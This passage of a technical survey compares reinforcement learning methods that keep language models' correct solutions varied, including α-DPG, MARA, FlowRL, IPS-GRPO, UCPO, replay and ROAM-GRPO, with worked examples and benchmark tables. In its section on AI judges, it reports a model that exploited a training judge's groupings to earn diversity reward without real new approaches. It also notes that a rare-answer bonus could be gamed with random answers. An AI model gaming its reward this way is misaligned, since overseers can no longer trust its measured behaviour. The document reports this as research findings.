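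The algorithm first estimates the acceptance rate. Sampling from the base model would work but would require extra computation, so α-DPG reuses the policy's own rollouts and averages v(y) b(y)/π(y) over them. Each A contributes 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, each B contributes 0.002/0.001 = 2, and each wrong answer contributes 0. Over many rollouts, the average approaches the correct value, 0.202. Kruszewski and colleagues used only four rollouts per problem, which gives a rough estimate. For example, two As and two wrong answers give 0.17. Still, estimating the acceptance rate in advance from 128 base-model samples brought no clear advantage.

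Next, the algorithm divides each rollout's target probability by its current probability. A ratio above 1 means that the policy produces the response too rarely. The ratio determines a pseudo-reward, which takes the place of the verifier's score:

R(y) = [p(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1

| Response | Target / policy | Pseudo-reward, α = 0.25 | Pseudo-reward, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (common, correct) | 1.65 | +0.46 | +0.0005 |
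| B (rare, correct) | 9.90 | +4.58 | +0.0023 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.25, B's reward is about ten times A's. At α = 0.999, the two correct answers get almost the same reward, about 1 more than a wrong answer gets, as they would if correct answers got 1 and wrong answers got 0.

To make the updates more stable, the algorithm caps the pseudo-reward at 10 and then subtracts a baseline, the average pseudo-reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. Without the cap, a response that the policy has almost stopped producing could receive an enormous pseudo-reward. The baseline cancels any constant added to every reward, so α-DPG with α very close to 1 is nearly the same as ordinary policy gradient.

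At α = 0, the method minimises forward KL. If each response has its own score, as in the earlier softmax example, the average update to a score is

π(y) × [p(y)/π(y) − 1] = p(y) − π(y)

The factor π(y) cancels, so the leading strategy loses the advantage it has under ordinary policy gradient. B's score rises by 0.0089 per unit step, about 22 times as much as under ordinary policy gradient (0.001 × 0.399 = 0.0004). Ordinary policy gradient also stops updating once the policy makes no mistakes, whereas here B's probability keeps rising until it reaches its target of 0.99%.

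These are averages, and the policy must still sample B before training can reinforce it. With B at 0.1%, a group of four rollouts contains it 0.4% of the time, so B's reinforcement comes in rare, large steps. Without the cap, training was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. But the cap also weakens the method for very rare strategies, where it is most needed. If B fell to 0.01%, its pseudo-reward at α = 0 would be 98, and capping it at 10 would remove about nine tenths of the average reinforcement.

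### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a simpler way to pursue the same target. It samples responses from the base model, discards the incorrect ones and fine-tunes on the rest. The correct responses are samples from the filtered model, so training on them minimises the forward KL from that target. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the gradient for each problem is the same as that of α-DPG at α = 0, except that α-DPG's has an extra factor of 1/Z, which gives more weight to problems the base model rarely solves. Ordinary fine-tuning on a pool of correct samples lacks this factor, so it favours easy problems.

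The fixed pool also wastes samples on hard problems, where most of the base model's answers are wrong, whereas a policy in training produces more correct responses as it improves. The model can also overfit to the pool. With 100 base-model samples per problem, only 18% of pools would contain B, and a model trained for many epochs on a pool without B would learn to omit it. The GSM8K experiment on prose and code showed a similar effect.

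### Results on theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG in the Lean experiments introduced earlier. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and used only problems known to be solvable, including the 200 test problems. Training lasted 200 steps, roughly three passes through the data, with 128 problems per step and four proofs per problem. The α-DPG runs used the same settings except α.

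In the table, "GRPO" is the Dr. GRPO variant without a KL penalty. RLOO, ReMax and GPG are other policy gradient methods. A tactic is a command that transforms a proof goal into simpler ones. The last column measures the variety of tactics as the chance that two drawn at random from a model's proofs of the same problem differ, averaged over problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic diversity |
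|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 0.79 |
| Reward for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 0.79 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% | 0.78 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 0.69 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 0.61 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 0.56 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 0.56 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 0.78 |
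| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 0.78 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 0.77 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% | 0.76 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 0.74 |
| α = 0.95 | 68.6% | 84.5% | 0.70 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 0.67 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 0.64 |
| α = 0.98 | 69.8% | 83.5% | 0.64 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 0.58 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 0.55 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 0.58 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 0.55 |

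Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increased pass@1 by almost 10 points but reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts from 177 to 163. This is the best evidence that the choice of divergence affects how much variety the model keeps, because the target was the same throughout. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to test whether the divergence has this effect by changing which reachable policy is best or by changing the path training takes. They had not yet tried this.

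The advantage over other methods is smaller. GRPO with a strong KL penalty solved 174 problems, three fewer than α-DPG at α = 0.25, and its pass@1 was only 1.3 points lower. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs matched α-DPG at α = 0.9 almost exactly. Gaps of a few problems mean little, since each problem is worth half a point and the count fell from 172 to 163 between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97. The main benefit of α-DPG may be that a single parameter, α, controls the whole trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

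The comparison also uses each run's final model. At α = 0.25, pass@1 rose by only 7 points, compared with 15 for GRPO, so some of the extra coverage may reflect a smaller change in the model. Comparing against an earlier GRPO checkpoint with a pass@1 of 62% would be fairer, because coverage may fall mainly late in training, as it did in the run by Yue and colleagues.

The changes on individual problems follow the same pattern. GRPO and α-DPG at α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy (solved in at least 80% of attempts), but other problems became unsolvable within 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, fewer problems became easy and only three became unsolvable. Since the number of solved problems rose from 173 to 177, the model must have solved seven that the starting model had not. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time,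 so the result is good evidence that coverage held steady but weak evidence that it grew.

Across the runs, models with more varied tactics generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. On one problem, 16 samples from the GRPO model were identical. But the diversity score counts failed proofs as well as successful ones, so a model's score can fall just because it makes fewer kinds of mistake. More diversity isn't always better, either. The starting model used slightly more varied tactics than α-DPG at α = 0.25 but solved fewer problems. All these results come from one model and one kind of task.

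### Rescaling the rewards

Instead of keeping the base model's odds, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a target in which every good response is equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps the usual KL penalty and changes the rewards. It takes as an anchor a good response y\* that the base model finds likely, and raises the reward of each less likely good response y to

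R(y\*) + β log[b(y\*)/b(y)]

The added term is the extra reward needed to make two modes equally likely under the rule given earlier. At β = 0.1, A's reward stays at 1 and B's becomes 1 + 0.1 × log 100 = 1.46. At the optimum, A and B each have a probability of almost exactly 50%, and wrong answers together have less than 0.01%. On problems with no good responses, the target stays close to the base model.

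GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules. It worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty.

However, the bonus depends on the probability of the exact text, so an unusual wording of A also gets a bonus. If A has 20 equally good wordings and B has five, a target that makes all 25 responses equally likely gives A 80% of the probability. Making the strategies equally likely would require a way to recognise them, and MARA is designed to work without one. Like α-DPG, MARA can only reward responses that appear in its rollouts.

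*SAGE* (2026) instead keeps the KL penalty but adjusts the base model's probabilities before using them as the reference. Where the base model gives several continuations a plausible chance, *SAGE* shifts probability towards the less common ones. The adjusted odds then carry over to the optimal policy.

### FlowRL and group-level matching

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also presents its method as matching a distribution instead of maximising reward. The target probability of a response is its probability under the base model, multiplied by exp(15 × reward) and normalised. A small extra network learns the normalising constant for each problem, and the policy trains on a squared error that is zero when its probabilities match the target.

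FlowRL's target has the same form as the optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at β = 1/15, or about 0.067. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for rollouts from the current policy, the squared error has the same expected gradient as the reverse KL, so FlowRL in its basic form follows the same average update as the standard objective. Any advantage over GRPO must come from the strength of the penalty or from practical changes, such as standardising rewards within each group and dividing log-probabilities by response length. Dividing by length also changes the target, because correct responses of different lengths no longer keep their relative odds under the base model.

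On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the average single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. Without a correction for rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy, it reached only 26.7%, below GRPO. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 48.4% for FlowRL and 38.3% for GRPO. For repeated sampling, Zhu and colleagues report pass@16 on LiveCodeBench, where FlowRL reached 56.3% and GRPO 52.3%. A language model acting as judge also rated FlowRL's solutions to AIME problems nearly twice as diverse as those of the next-best method, though it rated all responses, including wrong ones.

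*Beyond Mode Collapse* criticises FlowRL for still minimising reverse KL, which can leave out parts of the target. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they use reverse KL, and explain that they can sample from the policy but not from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which avoids this obstacle by working only within each group of rollouts. DMPO gives every rollout a target share proportional to exp(reward/temperature) and calculates the policy's share from the average log-probability per token. It then adds the squared difference between the two shares to the GRPO objective.

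A group-level target is easy to compute but weak. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1, in the middle of the range that worked best. Each correct rollout has a target share of 11.9% and each wrong one 4.4%, so the wrong rollouts together have 52% of the target. The matching term therefore needs GRPO to make the model accurate. The matching term also can't protect a strategy that is missing from the group. Its link to forward KL is loose, because the argument that squared error approximates forward KL near the target applies equally to reverse KL.

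The main tests used optimisation problems that have many valid solutions of differing quality, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. A quality ratio compares each answer with a conventional solver's, and invalid answers score zero.

| Training | Quality ratio, problems shown as images | Average accuracy, six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4% | 42.5% |
| FlowRL | 38.9% | 40.2% |
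| DMPO | 43.1% | 44.5% |

FlowRL trailed GRPO on mathematics here, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found, so its benefit seems to depend on the model and the training setup. DMPO did better than both, but it is unclear whether covering more solutions was the reason, because better answers to an optimisation problem can also come from more skill with one method. The matching term alone reached a quality ratio of 38.5%, about the same as GRPO alone. DMPO's output also had lower entropy than GRPO's, and the experiments did not measure how many different solutions each model found.

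### What filtering leaves unsolved

Even a policy that matched the filtered model exactly would rarely use a strategy that the base model rarely uses. In the example, a user would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing B, so one who draws eight would probably not see it. Filtering protects strategies from further loss, but making rare ones common requires a different target, such as MARA's, or a different base model, such as one fine-tuned on more varied solutions.

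Problems that the base model can't solve have no filtered target, because the acceptance rate is zero. The Lean experiment used only solvable problems, so this case didn't arise. In practice, problems that the policy rarely solves are also hard to train on. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 96% of groups of four rollouts contain no correct response. Every rollout in such a group has a pseudo-reward of −1, so subtracting the baseline leaves no training signal, just as in GRPO. Replaying stored solutions, which the next section covers, is one way to keep learning from rare successes.

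The filtered model also keeps any flawed reasoning that the verifier accepts. Lean's checker rejects such reasoning, but a verifier that compares only final answers can accept it. Suppose a base model answers a four-option question with sound reasoning 1% of the time and otherwise guesses, so that about 25% of its responses are right by luck. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts 26% of the responses, and 96% of those contain flawed reasoning. Preserving the odds among accepted responses would then mostly preserve variety in bad arguments.

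Finally, a low α increases coverage but produces more wrong answers. In the Lean experiment, α = 0.25 scored about 8 points below GRPO on a single attempt, a smaller loss than in Dymetman's three-token model. It caught up within 16 attempts, since the starting model had overtaken GRPO by then and α = 0.25 stayed ahead of the starting model throughout. A low α would therefore be better for someone who can check 16 or more proofs, and a high α for someone who takes the first answer.

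## Changing the rewards or replaying past solutions

Filtering trains the policy to match a fixed target distribution. Other remedies keep ordinary RLVR but change the reward for a correct rollout, or add training on solutions the current policy would rarely produce. Most try to offset the advantage that the leading strategy gains from being sampled more often.

### Giving rare solutions more weight

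Sinha and colleagues remove this advantage with inverse probability scaling. Their method, IPS-GRPO, divides each rollout's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome:

scaled reward = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

Here r(o) is the reward for outcome o, p̂(o) is that outcome's share of the group, and ε is a floor that stops the scaled reward from becoming too large. GRPO then runs as usual on the scaled rewards.

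Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, 8 reach correct outcome A, 2 reach correct outcome B, and 6 are wrong. Ignoring the floor, each A rollout earns 1/0.5 = 2 and each B rollout earns 1/0.125 = 8. The average reward is 2, so the A rollouts have an advantage of zero and only the B rollouts are reinforced. Under idealised updates, the policy settles when A and B each have a probability of 50%. If the rewards differ, each outcome's final share is proportional to its reward.

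The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and a program can list them all. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model found, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

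The estimate of an outcome's share is rough in small groups. With four rollouts per group, IPS-GRPO found 17.6% of the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO. With 16, it found between 33% and 44%, depending on the floor, and groups of 32 or 64 did no better. The 43.9% in the table is the best of the 15 settings in this test, so it probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, but the gaps on all three tasks are large.

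IPS-GRPO works only on tasks where different solutions lead to different outcomes. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, every correct rollout has the same outcome and gets the same scaled reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scaling and leaves ordinary GRPO. Even on the grid puzzle with 35 paths to one outcome and 7 to the other, IPS-GRPO kept both outcomes about equally common but still settled on a few paths to each.

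*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO) uses the policy's probability for each response instead of outcome labels. It keeps the total advantage of a group's correct rollouts the same but shifts some of it to the less probable ones. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, three of them each four times as probable as the fourth. If a fifth of the total advantage is divided among the rollouts in inverse proportion to their probability, the fourth rollout's advantage rises by 26% and each of the others falls by 9%.

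The researchers trained three models on 10,000 competition problems. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. It also includes pass@k training, which rewards sets of samples.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8% / 74.8% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 34.1% / 68.4% |
| UCPO | 39.7% / 78.3% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 33.9% / 73.2% |
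| pass@k training | 35.1% / 77.9% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 28.8% / 71.1% |

UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points and lowered pass@1 noticeably only for the smallest model. Its largest single gain, 13 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems. It is less clear that UCPO preserves different strategies, because, like MARA, it also gives extra weight to unusual wordings of the leading strategy. UCPO's correct solutions contained a larger share of distinct equations than GRPO's (0.215 against 0.182), but that score is one of the five that proved unreliable for counting approaches.

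Song and colleagues reward rare final answers, including wrong ones, to make the model explore problems it hasn't solved. They add a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to that problem during training. Counting answers is practical because the base model gives fewer than 50 different answers to a typical problem, even over many samples. A model could get the bonus by attaching a random answer to its usual reasoning, so the update applies only to the reasoning tokens.

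With this bonus, the models solved more training problems but did not consistently do better on new ones. The researchers suspect that the bonus made the models revisit wrong answers too often. Subtracting a constant from the bonus helped. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a negative one after that. Another version penalises answers that repeat within the current group, which aims more directly at variety when people use the model. Averaged over three seeds, both versions beat GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32. Once the model has solved a problem, however, the bonus can't favour one correct strategy over another, because they all lead to the same answer.

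### When a judge decides what is rare

An AI judge could supply the missing labels by sorting correct rollouts into approaches. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* tested this by adding a diversity reward to the training of Qwen2.5-3B. A judge based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grouped the correct rollouts for each problem by approach, and each rollout earned 1/√n, where n was the size of its group. Sixteen correct rollouts would earn a total of 4 if they all used one approach and 8 if they were split evenly among four. One variant used 1/n instead, and another used a smoothed version of the square root.

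The researchers then counted approaches with the training judge and a GPT-5.2 judge not used in training. The table shows the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

| Training | GPT-5.2 judge | Qwen judge (used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| GRPO with 1/√n reward | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| GRPO with smoothed reward | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| GRPO with 1/n reward | 1.49 | 1.71 |

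Every version of the reward left fewer approaches than GRPO alone when GPT-5.2 counted them. Before training, GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge did, but within the first few steps of training with the 1/√n reward, it counted fewer. By the end, GPT-5.2's count had fallen by 38%, compared with 18% for the Qwen judge's.

The model had learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge counted as new approaches and GPT-5.2 did not. A judge can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still make mistakes that training can exploit, because any rollout it wrongly places in a small group gets extra reward. The rewards didn't harm accuracy, as pass@1 on OlympiadBench was slightly higher than with GRPO alone. The experiment covers one small model and one training judge. A stronger judge might be harder to exploit, but the result would still need to be checked with a second judge.

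### Rewarding a set of samples

Another group of methods rewards a set of responses as a whole. In 2025, Zhipeng Chen and colleagues proposed training directly for pass@k, which counts a set of k responses as a success if any of them is correct. If p is the model's success rate on a problem, the gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this factor is 7.5 on a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 on one it solves half the time.

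Pass@k training therefore shifts effort to hard problems and nearly stops learning on problems the model already solves fairly often. In the comparison with UCPO, it lowered average pass@1 by 5 to 7 points relative to GRPO and raised pass@64 by 0.2 to 3.1 points. UCPO did better on both measures for all three models.

MaxRL (2026), which d'Aliberti and colleagues use as the basis for their own method, has a similar emphasis but keeps learning from easier problems. It divides each advantage by the group's average reward:

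A = (r − mean reward) / mean reward

In MaxRL, if only one of 16 rollouts is correct, it has an advantage of 15, and if eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1. If every rollout fails, there is no update. The average update that d'Aliberti and colleagues derive implies that MaxRL with 16 rollouts adds the gradient of pass@1, half the gradient of pass@2, a third of the gradient of pass@3 and so on up to pass@15. This sum equals the pass@1 gradient multiplied by 14 at a success rate of 1%, by 2 at 50% and by 1.1 at 90%.

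Neither method treats a rare correct strategy differently from a common one. For a given problem, both multiply the ordinary gradient by a single number, so the leading strategy's share still grows. Their benefit must come from how they divide training among problems, since training less on solved problems reduces the narrowing that can spread to unsolved ones. In a one-seed comparison on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, pass@32 was 87.5% before training, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% after MaxRL. On ModeBench, where the verifier can distinguish between solutions, average PCMD was only 0.02 higher with MaxRL than with Dr. GRPO.

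*SetPO* (2026) credits each rollout with the variety the set would lose without it, estimated from how similar the responses are in meaning. If three of four rollouts are near-copies, removing one of them changes little, but removing the fourth rollout eliminates most of the variety. Since the score depends on a numerical measure of similarity, a rollout may earn credit for unusual phrasing as well as for an unusual strategy.

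*Escaping the Mode* takes the idea of a set furthest by training the model to write several answers in a single response, with a confidence estimate for each. The model can see the answers it has already given and avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each answer is sampled independently. On question answering, medical diagnosis and coding, the paper reports that the model had greater diversity and coverage than models trained to give one answer, and that it used fewer tokens to produce several answers than competing methods did. Someone who draws many responses could still get much the same list each time, because the variety is within each response.

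### Replaying stored solutions

All the reward changes described so far depend on the current rollouts, so they can't reinforce a strategy that doesn't appear there. Replay avoids this limit by saving correct solutions and training on them again later.

d'Aliberti and colleagues keep a separate store for each training problem. The first time a rollout reaches a new mode, they save that solution, up to 16 modes per problem. Each update then includes ordinary learning from new rollouts plus a small replay term for one problem's store:

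L_replay = −(1/m) Σ_c log π(e_c|x) / |e_c|

Here m is the number of stored modes for problem x, e_c is the saved example of mode c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. Lowering this loss makes the saved examples more likely. A mode's weight in the loss doesn't depend on how often the model found it. Adding the method to MaxRL gives Re:Max, and adding it to Dr. GRPO gives Re:Dr.

In the simplified model with one score per mode, replay changes a stored mode's score in proportion to 1/m − π, where m is the number of stored modes and π is the mode's current probability. Suppose A has a probability of 98%, B has 1%, and both are stored. Before the replay term's small weight is applied, replay raises B's score by 0.49 and lowers A's by 0.48. The ordinary update would raise B's score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that in this model, a stored mode never vanishes while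 replay continues. Replay also provides a training signal when every new rollout for a problem fails.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B separates the effect of remembering a solution from that of balancing several. In one version, each store held only the first solution found. The table shows averages over the five ModeBench tasks.

| Training | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 44.4% | 0.004 |
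| With replay of the first solution found | 70.7% | 0.218 |
| With replay of every mode found (Re:Dr) | 79.6% | 0.372 |

Storing one solution per problem accounted for most of the gain in accuracy and variety. The first solutions found for different problems probably differ in kind, which would help keep the model from using one approach for all of them. Storing several modes per problem added more variety, mainly on graph colouring and Countdown. When modes were replayed in proportion to how often new rollouts reached them, rather than equally, the model found about 0.3 fewer extra modes per problem in eight responses, with no clear difference in accuracy.

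### The ModeBench comparison

The researchers compared replay with several other methods on the easiest level of ModeBench, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and five seeds. Re:Max raised average pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and had 1.9 times as many effective modes. The other methods' gains were mostly confined to single tasks. GAPO, a 2025 method that gives more reward to modes that are rare in the current group, had 2.9 times as many effective modes as Dr. GRPO on PantryPlan, more than Re:Max had. *SetPO* raised pass@8 on the Python task from 33.8% to 83.4%, and its clearest gain in variety was on PantryPlan. Averaged over the five tasks, PCMD rose by 0.32 with Re:Max, 0.23 with GAPO and 0.07 with SetPO.

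This comparison favours Re:Max in some respects. The same researchers designed the benchmark and the method, and replay sorts its stored solutions by the same labels that ModeBench uses to measure variety. UCPO and SetPO don't use those labels, but GAPO does, so access to them can't explain the whole gap. The researchers also ran the competing methods with preset settings rather than tuning them for ModeBench.

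A plain KL penalty did better than replay on some tasks. On PantryPlan, Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.3 reached a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, compared with 0.56 and 79.7% for Re:Dr. The penalty also did better on the Python task. The base model already used many modes on both tasks, so staying close to it preserved them. On MathIR, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for Re:Dr, and replay also did better on graph colouring. A penalty can preserve only the variety the base model already has, while replay can also keep modes that the model discovers during training.

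Replay helped less in a larger model. Adding it to MaxRL raised PCMD by 0.30 for Qwen2.5-0.5B but by 0.09 for Qwen2.5-3B. A test on Qwen2.5-7B used one seed and covered four tasks.

| Task | pass@8, MaxRL → Re:Max | PCMD, MaxRL → Re:Max |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 63.1% → 80.5% | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| Graph colouring | 39.6% → 81.8% | 0.06 → 0.35 |
| MathIR | 0% → 74.4% | undefined → 0.02 |
| PantryPlan | 76.0% → 77.9% | 0.38 → 0.35 |

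Some of these gains arose because the training that replay was compared with broke down. On MathIR, MaxRL raised pass@8 from the untrained model's 22.7% to 36.5% before it fell to zero. Replay prevented the breakdown but left the model using close to one mode per problem. On PantryPlan, both methods ended below the untrained model's 88%.

The results also depend on what counts as a mode, most of all on the Python task. When the researchers treated paired divisors, such as 2 and 41 for 82, as the same choice, Re:Dr's advantage on level 2 fell from 0.43 extra modes in eight responses to 0.08. With a plainer prompt, an advantage of 0.56 remained.

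The usefulness of the extra modes was tested by removing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, after the model had answered and checking whether any of four correct answers still worked. At least one still worked more often with Re:Dr than with Dr. GRPO, by 20 percentage points on graph colouring and by 8 to 10 on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan. On MathIR the difference was only 0.1 points.

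### Replay on ordinary mathematics

Most mathematics verifiers check only the final answer, so every correct solution gets the same label and the store holds one solution per problem. Re:Dr, which adds replay to Dr. GRPO, still had a higher pass@32 than Dr. GRPO alone on all six mathematics benchmarks that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested. On OlympiadBench, pass@32 fell from 62.8% to 54.6% under Dr. GRPO and was 62.0% with replay. Single-sample accuracy also improved, from 19.6% to 23.4%. Adding replay to MaxRL made little difference on the four benchmarks tested, at most 3.3 points in either direction. The gain for Dr. GRPO shows that replaying past solutions can protect coverage, but not that it preserves different strategies, because the store doesn't label solutions by strategy.

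Li and colleagues try to preserve several solutions per problem without labels, using a method called Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR). Before reinforcement learning begins, TAR draws 128 responses per problem from the base model, discards the wrong ones, and stores a few whose embeddings are far apart. A strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time has a 72% chance of appearing among 128 responses. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' setup, eight passes with 16 rollouts each also give 128 responses per problem, but the policy may narrow before it finds such a strategy. TAR's store, however, can't include anything the model first discovers during training.

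TAR replays a solution only if it has become less likely, on average per token, than it was under the base model. Within the solution, it trains only on tokens whose probability has fallen, weighting each by 1 minus the ratio of its current probability to its original one. A token at half its original probability gets a weight of 0.5, and one at a tenth gets 0.9. Without these restrictions, training on the stored solutions would make the model imitate a small fixed set.

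For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, averages over six mathematics benchmarks support this selectivity.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with constant training on the store | 21.7% | 45.3% |
| TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% |

Training constantly on stored solutions lost most of GRPO's gain in pass@1, while TAR kept it. However, TAR's improvement over GRPO in pass@8 is weak evidence, because more than four fifths of it comes from AMC 2023, where TAR solved three more of the 40 problems, and TAR did slightly worse than GRPO on two of the six benchmarks. The stored solutions were also chosen by embedding distance, so some of their variety may be in phrasing rather than reasoning strategy.

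### Asking for a second method during training

Replay can store only solutions the model has already produced. *ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) instead prompts the model for new ones. Training starts with ordinary GRPO in groups of eight rollouts. When enough of a group's rollouts are correct, the problem moves to a separate track, where the prompt presents one of the correct solutions as "Method 1" and asks the model to write a genuinely different "Method 2".

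The new solution must reach the right answer, and an AI judge must find its reasoning sound. The judge also rates how similar it is to Method 1, and the least similar acceptable solution, v, goes into training. To keep the model from forgetting its old approach, the researchers add the shortest of the original correct solutions, o. The loss is

L = −λ [log π(v|q) + log π(o|q)]

where q is the original problem and λ sets the strength of the update. Because q doesn't include Method 1 or the request for a different approach, the model learns to produce the alternative without being asked.

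Duan and Thomson trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 of the hardest MATH problems and tested it on 400 other MATH problems and 400 from Omni-MATH. At step 6,000, the method's pass@1 was much lower than GRPO's, at 55.5% against 69.7% on MATH and 14.4% against 20.5% on Omni-MATH. Peak pass@16 was about the same for both methods, at 89.8% against 91.0% on MATH and 43.2% against 41.3% on Omni-MATH.

Starting the separate track only after 5,000 steps of GRPO gave the best pass@16 on Omni-MATH, 46.0%. It solved 19 more problems than GRPO did at its peak. The true advantage may be smaller, because the 46.0% comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems, and pass@16 fluctuated in later steps.

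The evidence for more strategies is better, because the judge that counted them wasn't the one used in training. Among correct solutions, Claude Opus 5.5 found 0.25 more methods per problem than with GRPO on MATH, and 0.10 more on Omni-MATH with the delayed version. When incorrect attempts were included, the increases were 0.84 and 0.65, so much of the added variety was in approaches that the model tried but couldn't complete.

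In the failed experiment with a judge-scored reward, the judge's groupings determined the size of the reward. Here the judge only selects solutions that the model wrote when explicitly asked for another method, which may leave the model less room to exploit the judge's mistakes. The procedure works only if the model can produce a second method when asked, and in that case a user could also ask for one without further training.

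## Changing the prompt to reach other strategies

The remedies so far require retraining the model, but someone who has only the finished model can still change its input. Repeated sampling draws from the same distribution, π(y|x), so a strategy with a probability of 0.1% keeps that probability in every sample. Replacing the prompt x with another, x′, gives a different distribution, π(y|x′), in which the same strategy may be common.

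Writing the start of the response for the model has the most direct effect, because success then depends only on whether the model can finish. In the Countdown tests covered earlier, a trained model completed some openings it had abandoned about half the time.

Prompts differ in how much of the strategy they specify. Paraphrasing the problem specifies none of it, and asking for another method leaves the model to choose which one. Naming a concept directs the model to a particular idea, and supplying the opening of the solution fixes the first step.

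### Why varied prompts can beat repeated ones

Suppose strategy A never solves a problem and strategy B solves it in half of its attempts. With the ordinary prompt, the model uses B only 1% of the time. The user doesn't know which strategy works, but has one prompt that makes the model use A and another that makes it use B.

| How the user spends eight samples | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
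| Ordinary prompt every time | 3.9% |
| One of the two new prompts, picked at random, for all eight | 49.8% |
| A new prompt picked at random for each sample | 90.0% |
| Four samples with each new prompt | 93.8% |

Picking a prompt for each sample is much safer than committing to one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, build a theorem on this effect. Let F_N be the chance that N samples with the ordinary prompt all fail on a randomly chosen problem, and V_N the same chance with varied prompts. F_∞ and V_∞ are the limits as N grows. Then

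V_N ≤ (F_N − F_∞) / (1 + C_N) + V_∞

where V_∞ is no larger than F_∞, and C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε). Here μ measures how much the logarithm of the failure rate varies between prompts. The other quantity, ε, limits how much more often N samples fail, across all problems, if they all use one of the new prompts instead of the ordinary one. Paraphrases that all lead to strategy A have a small μ, and distracting prompts have a large ε. The theorem therefore favours prompts that succeed on different problems but are each about as good as the ordinary prompt overall.

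Dividing the samples evenly is better still. If two strategies succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and these differ, then

(1 − p₁)^(k/2) × (1 − p₂)^(k/2) < [1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2]^k

The left side is the chance that all k samples fail when each strategy gets half of them, and the right side is the chance that they all fail when the model picks a strategy at random each time. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this inequality to argue for an even split. In the example, however, the even split adds only 3.8 points, and most of the improvement comes from making B common. The argument also assumes that the model has no tendency to pick the better strategy. If the ordinary prompt led to B 99% of the time, the chance of solving the problem would be 99.6%, and an even split would lower it to 93.8%.

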